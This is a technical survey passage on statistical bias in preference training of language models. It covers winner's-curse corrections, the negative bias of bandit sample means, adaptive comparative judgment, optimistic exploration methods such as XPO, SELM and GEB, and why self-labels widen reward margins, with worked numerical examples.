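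A second model could provide the check if its errors were independent of the first model's. If both models' errors are normal and equal in size, a correlation of ρ between them leaves a fraction ρ of the overstatement. At a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement of 1.25 would fall only to about 1.13. Two policies trained on separate halves of the preference data would still share a base model and probably many of its biases. The policy from the previous round would be an even weaker check because, like the old copy of the network in Double DQN, it is an earlier version of the model being checked.

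*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes how a policy, meaning a rule for assigning treatments to people, is chosen instead of correcting the estimate afterwards. The method balances a policy's expected improvement against its chance of passing a later significance test on held-out data. The test uses outcomes collected under the old policy and weights each one by the probability of its treatment under the new policy divided by the probability under the old policy. Large ratios make the test noisy, so the policy most likely to pass stays close to the old one.

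The KL penalty in preference training also favors small changes, but it doesn't account for the precision of a later test. A language model can supply the probabilities the test requires, but the ratios for whole answers quickly become extreme. In the first worked example, answer A's log-probability was 8 higher under the policy than under the reference policy, which gives a ratio of almost 3,000, and a few answers like that would dominate the result.

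It is unclear whether anyone has applied these corrections to implicit rewards. The review by Neufeld and colleagues doesn't discuss preference training. Bakshi and colleagues come closer, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the abilities of top-ranked competitors from pairwise comparisons. They suggest AI model leaderboards as one use, but there the method would evaluate whole models rather than the answers a model selects for its own training.

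## How bandit algorithms bias the data they collect

Corrections for selection usually assume that the scores were right on average before anyone picked a winner. That assumption can fail when early scores determine which data to collect next, as in iterative DPO. Statisticians study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards around an average that the learner doesn't know. After each choice, or pull, the learner sees a reward only from the arm it pulled.

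The learner is designed to seek high rewards, so it tends to return to arms that have given high rewards before. The resulting data are adaptive, meaning that their collection depended on earlier results. The natural estimate of an arm's value is its sample mean, the average of its rewards so far. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that each arm's sample mean is too low on average, even though the learner favors arms with high sample means.

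Their theorem has two conditions. The first is that, all else equal, a higher sample mean never stops the learner from choosing an arm. The second is that when the learner doesn't choose an arm, that arm's past rewards don't affect which of the others it chooses. The greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the highest sample mean, meets both conditions. So do common algorithms that add a bonus for rarely pulled arms, and versions of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw. When both conditions hold, the sample mean of every arm is on average at or below its true mean at any time fixed in advance. The two are equal on average only if the arm's own rewards don't affect how often the learner pulls it.

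The bias arises because luck affects how much more data an arm receives. If an arm's first rewards are too high, the learner pulls it again, and the new rewards bring its average back down. If they are too low, the learner switches to other arms, and the average stays too low.

### An example with three pulls

Suppose two arms give standard normal rewards, so each has a true mean of 0. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls the one that did better again. The higher of the first two rewards averages +0.56 and the lower averages −0.56. The third reward averages 0, so the sample mean of the arm pulled twice falls to +0.28 on average, while the other arm's stays at −0.56. Each arm is equally likely to be pulled twice, so the bias of each arm's sample mean is (0.28 − 0.56) / 2 = −0.14.

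The winner's curse is still present. The third pull reverses the order of the two arms one time in six, and whichever arm ends up ahead has a sample mean 0.35 too high on average.

| Arm whose value we estimate | Average error of its sample mean |
|---|---|
| An arm named in advance | −0.14 |
| The leader after two pulls | +0.28 |
| The other arm after two pulls | −0.56 |
| The arm ahead after three pulls | +0.35 |
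| The arm behind after three pulls | −0.63 |

Both biases come from the same data. Nie and colleagues point out that the arm with the highest estimated reward tends to be overestimated, but which arm that is varies from one run to the next.

Pulling the leading arm again weakens the winner's curse. After two pulls, the leading arm is overrated by 0.56. A third pull of a randomly chosen arm lowers this to 0.49, while a third pull of the leading arm lowers it to 0.35 because it always tests the estimate most likely to be too high.

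In simulations where each reward had a standard deviation of 1, Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37 after 8 to 40 pulls. Under the greedy rule, a bias of about −0.2 remained after 1,000 pulls, because the learner never went back to some arms.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of an arm named in advance:

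bias = −Cov(sample mean, number of pulls) / average number of pulls

In the three-pull example, the covariance is 0.21 and the average number of pulls is 1.5, so the formula again gives a bias of −0.14. The formula holds because an arm's total reward is, on average, its true mean times its average number of pulls. For the same reason, pooling the individual rewards from many runs would give the true mean. Averaging the runs' sample means gives a biased estimate because a run that stopped pulling the arm after one bad reward counts as much as a run that pulled it many times.

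Shin and colleagues call a sampling rule optimistic if higher rewards from an arm lead the learner to pull it more often. This differs from the optimism of exploration bonuses, which favor an arm because its value is uncertain. Optimistic sampling biases sample means downward. Shin and colleagues also study two other decisions that bias the means upward.

Optimistic stopping means ending the experiment sooner when rewards are high. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, the share of heads averages 69% instead of 50%. Optimistic choosing means reporting on an arm because its results were good, which is the winner's curse.

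When an experiment combines all three, the net bias can have either sign. The theorem in the paper by Nie and colleagues covers only a fixed arm at a fixed time, so Shin and colleagues call the paper's title misleading for practitioners. Shin and colleagues prove that with lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, the sample mean of the arm it finally reports is always biased upward. Nie and colleagues had used the same algorithm to show that the sample means of individual arms are biased downward.

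Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, add rewinding to sampling, stopping and choosing. In rewinding, an analyst returns to an earlier moment because the results looked good then. Preference training can involve all four decisions. The policy determines which answers are sampled, and a developer may stop when the average score reaches a target, choose the best-scoring of several models, or go back to the checkpoint with the highest score. Of these, only the sampling would tend to make scores too low.

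### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the error in a sample mean is approximately normal and centered on zero, with a spread that depends on a known number of observations. When data are collected adaptively, the number of observations depends partly on those errors.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* with a trial of two equally good arms. In the first half, each participant has an even chance of receiving either arm. In the second half, 90% of participants receive the arm that did better in the first. With T participants and a reward variance of 1, each arm's sample mean has a bias of about −0.27/√T. The standard error is about 1.2/√T for the arm that leads at halftime and 1.8/√T for the other. Both the bias and the standard error shrink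 in proportion to 1/√T, so a larger trial doesn't make the bias negligible relative to the standard error.

The timing of the adaptation matters too. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider a similar trial in which the length of the first phase can vary. If that phase's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the trial grows, the sample mean becomes approximately normal again, because nearly all the data come from after the decision. If its share stays at half, the sample mean remains non-normal however large the trial. Iterative DPO with a few large rounds looks more like the second case.

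In algorithms that adapt after every pull, ordinary confidence intervals become valid in large samples if each arm's number of pulls settles near a predictable value. Lai and Wei introduced this condition, called stability, in 1982. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) shows that nine algorithms designed to minimize worst-case losses violate it, although the simpler UCB-1 satisfies it. With Thompson sampling, an arm's number of pulls stays unpredictable only if the arm ties with another for best, according to *Thompson sampling* (2026).

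Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain why ordinary confidence intervals can fail when arms are tied. When two arms are equally good, only noise separates their sample means, and this noise stays large enough relative to the learner's uncertainty to keep influencing the next choice. Making uncertain arms more attractive evens out the pulls and makes ordinary confidence intervals valid again, but the learner also pulls inferior arms more often. Near-ties are probably common among a language model's answers, since many wordings can be about equally good.

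### What reweighting repairs

Inverse probability weighting divides each reward by the probability that the learner would choose that arm at that moment, then divides the total by the number of rounds. This removes the bias, because rewards count for more when they come from an arm the learner has become less likely to choose. But it makes the precision unpredictable. In the second half of the trial above, each participant adds a variance of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 to the estimate for the leading arm and 1/0.1 = 10 to the estimate for the other. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a version of this method had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected average.

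Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, use a less extreme weight, the square root of the ratio of a fixed probability to the actual one. If the fixed probability is 0.5 and the learner chooses an arm with probability p, each round contributes a variance of p · (0.5/p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The variance therefore doesn't depend on earlier random results, and a suitably scaled version of the estimate is normal in large samples. This gives valid confidence intervals but doesn't remove all the bias from the estimate. In the two-stage trial, these weights would reduce the bias from about −0.27/√T to −0.15/√T.

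The method also works for logistic regression with yes-or-no outcomes, and logistic regression has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. But Zhang and colleagues assume that some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) drops that assumption. In its simulations, 95% intervals contained the target 93% to 95% of the time when the algorithm kept every arm's probability of being chosen away from zero. Coverage was sometimes lower for an algorithm that explored less over time.

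No weighting can recover information about an arm the learner has stopped pulling. Hadad and colleagues note that if an aggressive algorithm tries an arm only a limited number of times, even an endless experiment won't reveal its value.

### From arms to answers

A language model rarely gives exactly the same long answer twice, so the closest equivalent of an arm is a kind of answer, such as a brief reply or one with a worked example. When an outside judge labels the answers, the bandit results suggest that overestimates should get corrected, because the policy keeps producing the overrated kinds and the judge keeps evaluating them. The errors that last would mostly be underestimates of kinds of answer that the policy has stopped giving. The policy would then miss improvements, although the top-scoring answer could still be overrated.

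Self-labels remove the correction that a real reward would provide. If the learner in the three-pull example replaces the third reward with its own current estimate for the leading arm, the leader's average stays at +0.56 and the other arm's at −0.56. Each arm's negative bias disappears, but the leader is overrated by 0.56 instead of 0.35, and an analyst who counts the third value as real data will be too confident in the leader's average. Self-labeled DPO can be worse because it also widens the margin.

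The analogy with bandits is weaker here because a language model's answers all share the same weights, whereas in the simplest bandits a reward from one arm changes only that arm's estimate. Training on one answer therefore changes the scores of others, including kinds the policy no longer gives. This could raise the score of an underrated answer that resembles one the judge prefers, or spread an error to answers that no judge has seen. The theorem of Nie and colleagues covers neither case. Ordinary confidence intervals are still unreliable when parameters are shared. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that many common algorithms don't satisfy the version of stability that such models require, so the intervals contain the true value too rarely.

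*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) studies models that choose which examples to have labeled, and derives weights that remove the resulting bias. The bias can harm linear regression, but removing it might not improve a neural network, because the bias acts as regularization and can help the network make better predictions on new data.

The other difference is that a preference label compares two answers instead of measuring the value of one. Education researchers have studied a similar problem in comparative judgment, where examiners compare pairs of essays and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. Adaptive versions pair essays that have done about equally well so far. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) shows that this pairing can produce a reported reliability above 0.8 even when the judgments are random. For real essays,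 *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when examiners compared every pair in a subset of the same essays.

Suppose all the essays are equally good. They are paired at random in the first round, and then winners face winners and losers face losers. The second round can't show that the first-round winners were lucky, because none of them meets a first-round loser. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two rounds without a penalty on extreme scores would place the two groups infinitely far apart. In a bandit, pulling an overrated arm again corrects its estimate, but comparing two equally overrated essays doesn't show that either is overrated.

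Penalizing extreme scores doesn't always remove this bias. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 items over 20 rounds and tested four penalties. All four greatly reduced the bias when items were paired at random, but only one worked when items were paired with opponents that had similar records. A further correction, which estimates the bias by simulating new data from the fitted model, removed most of the remaining bias.

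Muldrew and colleagues do the opposite of this adaptive pairing and send the judge the pairs with the largest margins, which directly tests whether high-scoring answers beat low-scoring ones. Ordinary iterative DPO is closer to the essay problem because both answers come from the current policy. The judge can pick the better of the two, but can't tell whether both are worse than a kind of answer the policy no longer gives.

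## Deliberate optimism in online preference learning

Deliberately overrating a kind of answer can keep a policy from neglecting it. Theorists call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts on the most favorable view of its options that the data still allow. Xie and colleagues explain that this works because the learner either earns a high reward or, if the favorable view is wrong, gets data that help to correct it.

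Suppose a judge has rated 100 brief replies and only 4 replies with a worked example, and the margin of error after n ratings is 1/√n.

| | Ratings | Average | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief replies | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worked examples | 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A greedy learner keeps giving brief replies and never finds out whether worked examples are worth 0.7. An optimistic learner compares the highest plausible values, so it tries worked examples. If their average stays at 0.3, their highest plausible value falls below 0.6 after eight more ratings, and the learner returns to brief replies.

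A pessimistic learner compares the lowest plausible values and chooses brief replies. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, where the learner never gets a new rating for the option it picks, so an overestimate would go uncorrected. It also weakens the winner's curse by subtracting the most from estimates based on the least data.

### Optimism without margins of error

It is very hard to compute reliable margins of error for a network as large as a language model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the need for them. Their method, VPO, looks for a reward function that fits the labels and also promises a high value to a policy that pursues it:

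minimize: loss on the labels − α · V(r)

Here V(r) is the highest penalized reward any policy could achieve if r were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the optimism. For a fixed dataset, VPO changes the minus sign to a plus, which makes it pessimistic.

The formula needs one more condition, because adding a positive constant to every reward raises V(r) without changing any predicted preference. The learner could therefore increase V(r) without limit and learn nothing. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the answers of a fixed "calibration policy" to have an average reward of zero. V(r) then equals −β times the average of log(π/π₀) over the calibration policy's answers, so optimism lowers the probability of those answers and pessimism raises it.

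### XPO step by step

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps:

1. For a new prompt, sample one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which stays fixed.
2. Have an outside judge choose the better answer, and add the pair to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Train a new policy to minimize the DPO loss over all pairs, plus α times the sum of log π(y|x) over all the reference policy's answers so far.

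At the end, XPO keeps whichever round's policy does best on validation data.

The added term seems only to punish reference answers, but it has the same effect as V(r). For an optimal policy, the formula that links reward and policy gives

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

The left side is the best penalized reward available for the prompt. If an answer's true reward is 1 and the policy gives it as often as the reference policy does, the value implied by the policy is 1. With β = 0.1, lowering the answer's log-probability by 10 raises the implied value to 2.

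The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on margins. XPO deliberately shifts probability toward unlabeled answers, a shift that Lambert counts among DPO's weaknesses, and then has the judge compare some of those answers with reference answers. Bad answers lose, and the DPO loss then lowers their probability relative to the reference answers.

Xie and colleagues also note that the algorithm can fail to explore if it samples both answers from the current policy instead of taking one from the reference policy, even when the reference policy covers the good answers well. As with the essays, comparisons within one group don't show how that group ranks against another.

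### What the guarantee says

Xie and colleagues first prove that ordinary online DPO can fail. In their example, there are two possible answers, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy that DPO produces stays at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with one pair collected per round. That is 6 rounds for β = 0.05 but about 134,000 for β = 0.01, so the problem is serious only when β is small relative to the scale of the rewards.

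For XPO, they prove that the shortfall of the best policy after T rounds is, with high probability, at most about

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log N / T)

leaving out constants and factors that grow logarithmically with T. R is the range of the true rewards, V is a limit on the size of the implicit rewards, and N is the number of policies that the model can represent. C, the coverability, measures how well one ideally chosen distribution of answers could cover the answers of all those policies. In the two-answer example it is at most 2, because a fair coin picks each answer at least half as often as any policy does. Guarantees for passive methods depend instead on how well the reference policy covers those answers, which can be exponentially worse.

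Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels. The factor e^(2R) is a bigger problem. If rewards span 3 points, it multiplies the number of labels in the bound by e^12, or about 160,000. Comparisons between very unequal answers almost always come out the same way, so they provide little information about the size of the difference.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

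Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three large rounds, with a separate preference model as the judge. XPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. They warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be noise.

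### SELM and its higher implicit rewards

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same loss in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, updates the reference policy every round. For each prompt, it adds one new answer to the two already in the dataset, has a small external model rank all three, and trains on the best and the worst.

On held-out prompts, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of the intended optimism. However, the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so an increase in the implicit reward for these answers must come with a decrease for others. The finding also doesn't show that SELM ranks answers better, because the margin between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change if both rewards rise by the same amount.

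| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 22.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 22.2% | 33.2% |
| SELM, three rounds | 24.3% | 34.7% |

Most of the improvement in these 2024 results comes from iterative DPO, and optimism adds about 2 points. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, SELM's advantage was 0.15 for Zephyr and 0.07 for Llama. A very small α made SELM behave like iterative DPO, and a large one made it less effective. Raising α also shifted the model's answers toward higher scores from the external ranker, but that ranker also supplied the training labels, so this isn't independent evidence of better answers.

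### Bonuses that favor familiar answers

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind these bonuses doesn't produce optimism. They start from V(r) without a calibration policy and replace the reward with the policy's implicit reward. For each prompt, V(r) is then β times the logarithm of the average of π/π₀ over the reference policy's answers. That average equals the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always 1, so the bonus is always zero and training gives the same result as plain DPO.

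The result is different when the penalty uses another measure of distance instead of the KL divergence. For a broad family of such measures, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it pulls the policy back toward answers that are already likely under the reference policy. Li and colleagues tested this bonus with two alternative measures on two models. It lowered the win rate by 1 to 4 points in three of the four cases and raised it slightly in the fourth.

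This objection doesn't show that XPO, SELM or VPO fails in practice. VPO's calibration condition keeps the bonus from canceling, and XPO and SELM directly lower the probability of reference answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses work in practice but point out that the derivations don't extend beyond the KL divergence. They also note that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected answers, which don't meet the theory's condition.

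The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) adds a term to the reward inside V(r) that depends on the reference policy and offsets the pull toward it. The more often the reference policy gives an answer, the less the resulting bonus must encourage the new policy to give it. One version subtracts the new policy's average probability on reference answers. The bonuses that XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice are special cases of GEB.

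Li and colleagues compared the methods under the usual KL penalty, using a separate reward model as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate against the model before training.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

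Each of the three older methods beats iterative DPO on at most one model. GEB beats it on both, but leads the best older method by about 1 point, and a different version of GEB comes first on each model.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested optimism where it should help most. They trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts, using an automatic checker to label answers right or wrong. With 16 attempts per problem, DPO solved 57.8% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, while the versions of GEB solved between 64.6% and 65.8%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, DPO solved 23.2% and GEB between 28.2% and 29.5%. These gains are much larger than those in the chat experiments, which suggests that optimism helps more when the reference policy rarely produces good answers. The experiment didn't include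 XPO or SELM, so it supports exploration bonuses in general more than the specific repair.

### Comparisons that miss the important difference

An optimistic algorithm can also try the right answers but compare them with poorly chosen ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with two examples of three answers each.

In the example for VPO, answer A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Suppose the calibration policy always gives A. VPO draws both answers from its current policy, and the first pair leaves out A 4/9 of the time. The label then gives no information about A, so the bonus can push A's estimated reward to the lowest possible value and that of B or C to the highest. The policy almost stops giving A, and later pairs compare B and C, so no label shows that they are worse than A. For β = 0.1 and rewards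 between 0 and 1, Li and Yan's bound gives at least a 16% chance that VPO stays half a point or more below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds.

XPO and SELM, in the form that Li and Yan analyze, avoid this by comparing new answers with reference answers, but that fails if the reference answers are too weak. Suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 8, and the reference policy gives B and C only once each in 10,000 samples. Both B and C beat A nearly every time, so the labels don't show which is better, and the bonus pushes both to the maximum reward. The policy then gives each about half the time. With β = 0.1, it scores about 0.93 points below the best policy. The proven bound is much weaker. It guarantees at least a 1-in-64 chance of a shortfall of 0.01 or more for up to 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with the guarantee for XPO, whose factor e^(2R) already allows for very slow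 learning when rewards are far apart.

Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, and using the latest policy as the calibration policy for the next update. In the last example, once both policies split their answers between B and C, half of the pairs would compare B with C. The judge would choose B in 88% of those pairs, so the policy would soon learn to prefer B.

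With this change, the total shortfall grows with the number of rounds, T, as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 for β = 0.1. The standard rate is slightly better, at T^0.5, but the new bound has no factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards or with 1/β. But the evidence is purely theoretical. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and the bound grows with the length of that list, which for a language model would contain every possible text.

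### When no bonus is needed

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty can provide enough exploration by itself. The algorithm pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy, as XPO does, but uses no optimism bonus. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses its reward estimates unchanged; the policy still samples answers at random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any answer is at least e^(−1/β) times the reference policy's. Every answer the reference policy can give therefore remains possible, so the judge can still correct an underestimate of its reward.

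The total shortfall then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1 with six possible answers, and found that optimistic methods did only slightly better than greedy sampling. This is consistent with the lower bound for online DPO, which is severe only when β is small. Wu and colleagues also prove a similar result for fixed data without pessimism, provided the data cover the reference policy's answers well.

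### When deliberate and accidental overestimates differ

When a model overestimates an answer's reward, a judge's label corrects the estimate in the same way whether the overestimate was deliberate or accidental. Even an accidental overestimate can lead to useful exploration if the policy tries the answer and the judge compares it with a better one.

Deliberate optimism differs from accidental error mainly in which answers get overrated. Accidental errors go in both directions, and the policy may never revisit the answers it underrates. A well-designed bonus raises neglected answers in particular, and it should matter less as labels accumulate. In the guarantee for XPO, the optimism coefficient α shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds. An accidental preference for long answers doesn't shrink on such a schedule, and more labels won't remove it if the judge shares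 it. Optimism doesn't protect against a biased judge either, and it could help the policy more quickly find the answers that exploit the bias.

Deliberate optimism is also a problem in the last round, because the final update still includes the bonus but no judge will label the answers it promotes. Choosing among the policies on validation data, as XPO does, provides a check at that point.

Deliberate optimism loses its advantage if the policy labels its own pairs. The policy's own answers have an average implicit reward of β · KL(π ‖ π₀), which is never negative, while the reference policy's answers have an average of −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. A self-labeling version of XPO would therefore tend to prefer the policy's own answers to reference answers, regardless of quality, and the bonus would widen the gap by further lowering the scores of reference answers.

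## Mathematical models of a policy that shapes its own training data

A label from an outside judge adds new information to training, however the pair was chosen, while a label from the model itself repeats information already in its weights. The DPO loss has the same form for both kinds of label, so their effects differ because the labels are generated with different probabilities.

### Outside labels and the likelihood

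Suppose a developer collects pairs one at a time. A selection rule picks each prompt and its two answers, using anything already seen: earlier prompts, answers and labels, and any score computed from them. An outside judge then picks a winner w and a loser l. Let q be the probability that the rule picks this pair, given the history. For a candidate reward r, the log-probability of the whole dataset is

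Σ log q(pair | history) + Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The first sum doesn't depend on r, because the policy that generated the answers and the margins that ranked the pairs came from earlier data and are fixed by the time the developer fits r. The best-fitting reward therefore maximizes the second sum, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. So a developer who sends the judge the pairs with the largest margins, as Muldrew and colleagues do, doesn't need to correct the loss.

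The argument fails if selection depends on the new label. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the score also ranks A higher, and the developer keeps a pair only when its label contradicts the score. Then B is labeled the winner in every pair kept. The filter that Qi and colleagues propose also favors pairs whose labels contradict the score, so if the judge is noisy, some of the pairs it keeps will be mislabeled.

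Maximum-likelihood estimates that ignore selection can still be biased. In the bandit with three pulls, the sample mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and it is too low by 0.14 on average. The likelihood argument shows only that the estimates are consistent, meaning that the error shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate. Consistency requires that a reward function the model can represent matches the judge's preferences. It also requires coverage, which fails if the policy stops giving some kinds of answer. Iterative DPO often trains each round on only the newest pairs, so it also relies on the weights to preserve what the model learned from older labels.

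### When no available reward fits

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so it can't represent every reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one that the model can represent, and that which function is closest depends on how many times each pair of answers is compared.

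In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy has one parameter. Moving it in one direction makes B more likely and A less likely, and moving it in the other direction does the opposite.

| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | Probabilities of A, B and C after DPO | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
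| 10, 10, 10 | 48%, 21%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 21%, 47%, 32% | 0.90 |

With 50 comparisons between B and C, the policy can best fit the data by raising the probability of B, which lowers the probability of A. The policy is then worse than before training, even though every label is correct. A rule that selects pairs by their margins determines how many comparisons of each pair are in the data, so it can cause this result.

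A model with only one adjustable number is an extreme case. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a fix that gives the fitted rewards extra freedom during training. In their tests on language models, its advantage over DPO was largest when they trained only a small part of the network, which suggests that the problem is less severe when more weights can change.

Human preferences may also fail to fit any reward function, even when the model can represent every such function. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this case with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and unlimited outside labels. They prove that DPO reaches the same solution under every sampling distribution only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, the solution depends on the sampling distribution, even with unlimited data.

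Their condition for the DPO solution requires that, for each answer, the fitted model's predicted win rate against the sampled opponents equal the actual one. The implicit reward therefore ranks answers by their average win rate against the answers the developer sampled. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. B can rank above A if C is sampled often enough, even though A usually beats B.

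| Shares of A, B and C among sampled answers | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 31.7% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 54.0% | 48.5% | 30.5% |

DPO ranks B first under equal sampling and A first when the sample favors better answers, so sampling from an improving policy can correct a ranking. Chen, He and colleagues study a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They prove that whenever one answer beats all others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, but that no single distribution does so for every set of preferences.

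### The gradient of a self-label

Let m be the reward margin of A over B, and p the probability that the label marks A as better. The average DPO loss for the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and that of log(1 − σ(m)) is −σ(m). The derivative of the loss is therefore −p(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p)σ(m), which simplifies to

σ(m) − p

Training lowers the margin when the model's predicted probability is higher than the label's and raises it when the predicted probability is lower. In the first worked example, the margin was 1.1 and the model gave A a 75% chance of being better.

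| Source of the label | p | σ(m) − p | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who prefers B 80% of the time | 0.20 | +0.55 | Falls to −1.4 |
| The model's own belief | 0.75 | 0 | None |
| The model's belief, rounded to a definite winner | 1 | −0.25 | Rises without limit |

If the model uses its belief as a soft label, every pair has a gradient of zero and training changes nothing. Drawing the winner at random, with a 75% chance of A, also gives a gradient of zero on average but adds noise. Only rounding the belief to a hard label moves the margin consistently, always away from zero, whether or not the model was right. The growth slows as the margin widens. If the margin changes at a rate equal to the size of the gradient, it grows from 1.1 to 2.5 after 10 units of training and to 4.6 after 100.

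Rounding also puts the most weight on the least reliable labels. A margin of 0.1 produces a gradient of size 0.48, while a margin of 3 produces one of 0.05. A self-labeling method that used random pairs would learn mostly from pairs whose labels are nearly random. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in their work on bootstrapping with implicit rewards, avoid many of these pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

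Because the same weights score every pair, training on hard self-labels can still correct some mistakes. If the model orders most pairs of a certain kind correctly, the combined updates from those pairs may reverse the margin of a similar pair that it orders incorrectly. Training would instead strengthen a widespread error, such as a preference for length.

The gradient for soft labels is zero only if scoring and training use the same reference policy. Suppose the developer replaces the training reference with the current policy at the start of each round, but still computes the labels from margins against the original model. The training margin then starts at zero, and training on a soft label of 75% raises it to 1.1. Added to the 1.1 the policy already had, this gives a margin of 2.2 against the original model. The next round gives 4.4. The margin doubles every round, even though the labels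 contain no new information.

### Sampling from a more concentrated policy

Chen, He and colleagues do most of their analysis on IPO because, unlike DPO with general preferences, it has an exact solution. IPO maximizes the chance that the policy's answer beats a sampled one, minus the usual KL penalty. If w(y) is the average chance that answer y beats an answer from the sampling distribution, the solution is

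π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z

This is the formula behind DPO with the win rate in place of the reward. The policy depends on the opponents because the win rate does.

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 1 for answer A, 0 for B and −4 for C. A and B beat C almost every time, so comparisons with C provide little information about whether A or B is better. For β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the share of C among the sampled answers strongly affects the result.

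| Share of C, with the rest split evenly between A and B | Odds of A over B in the IPO policy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 33% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 8.1 to 1 |

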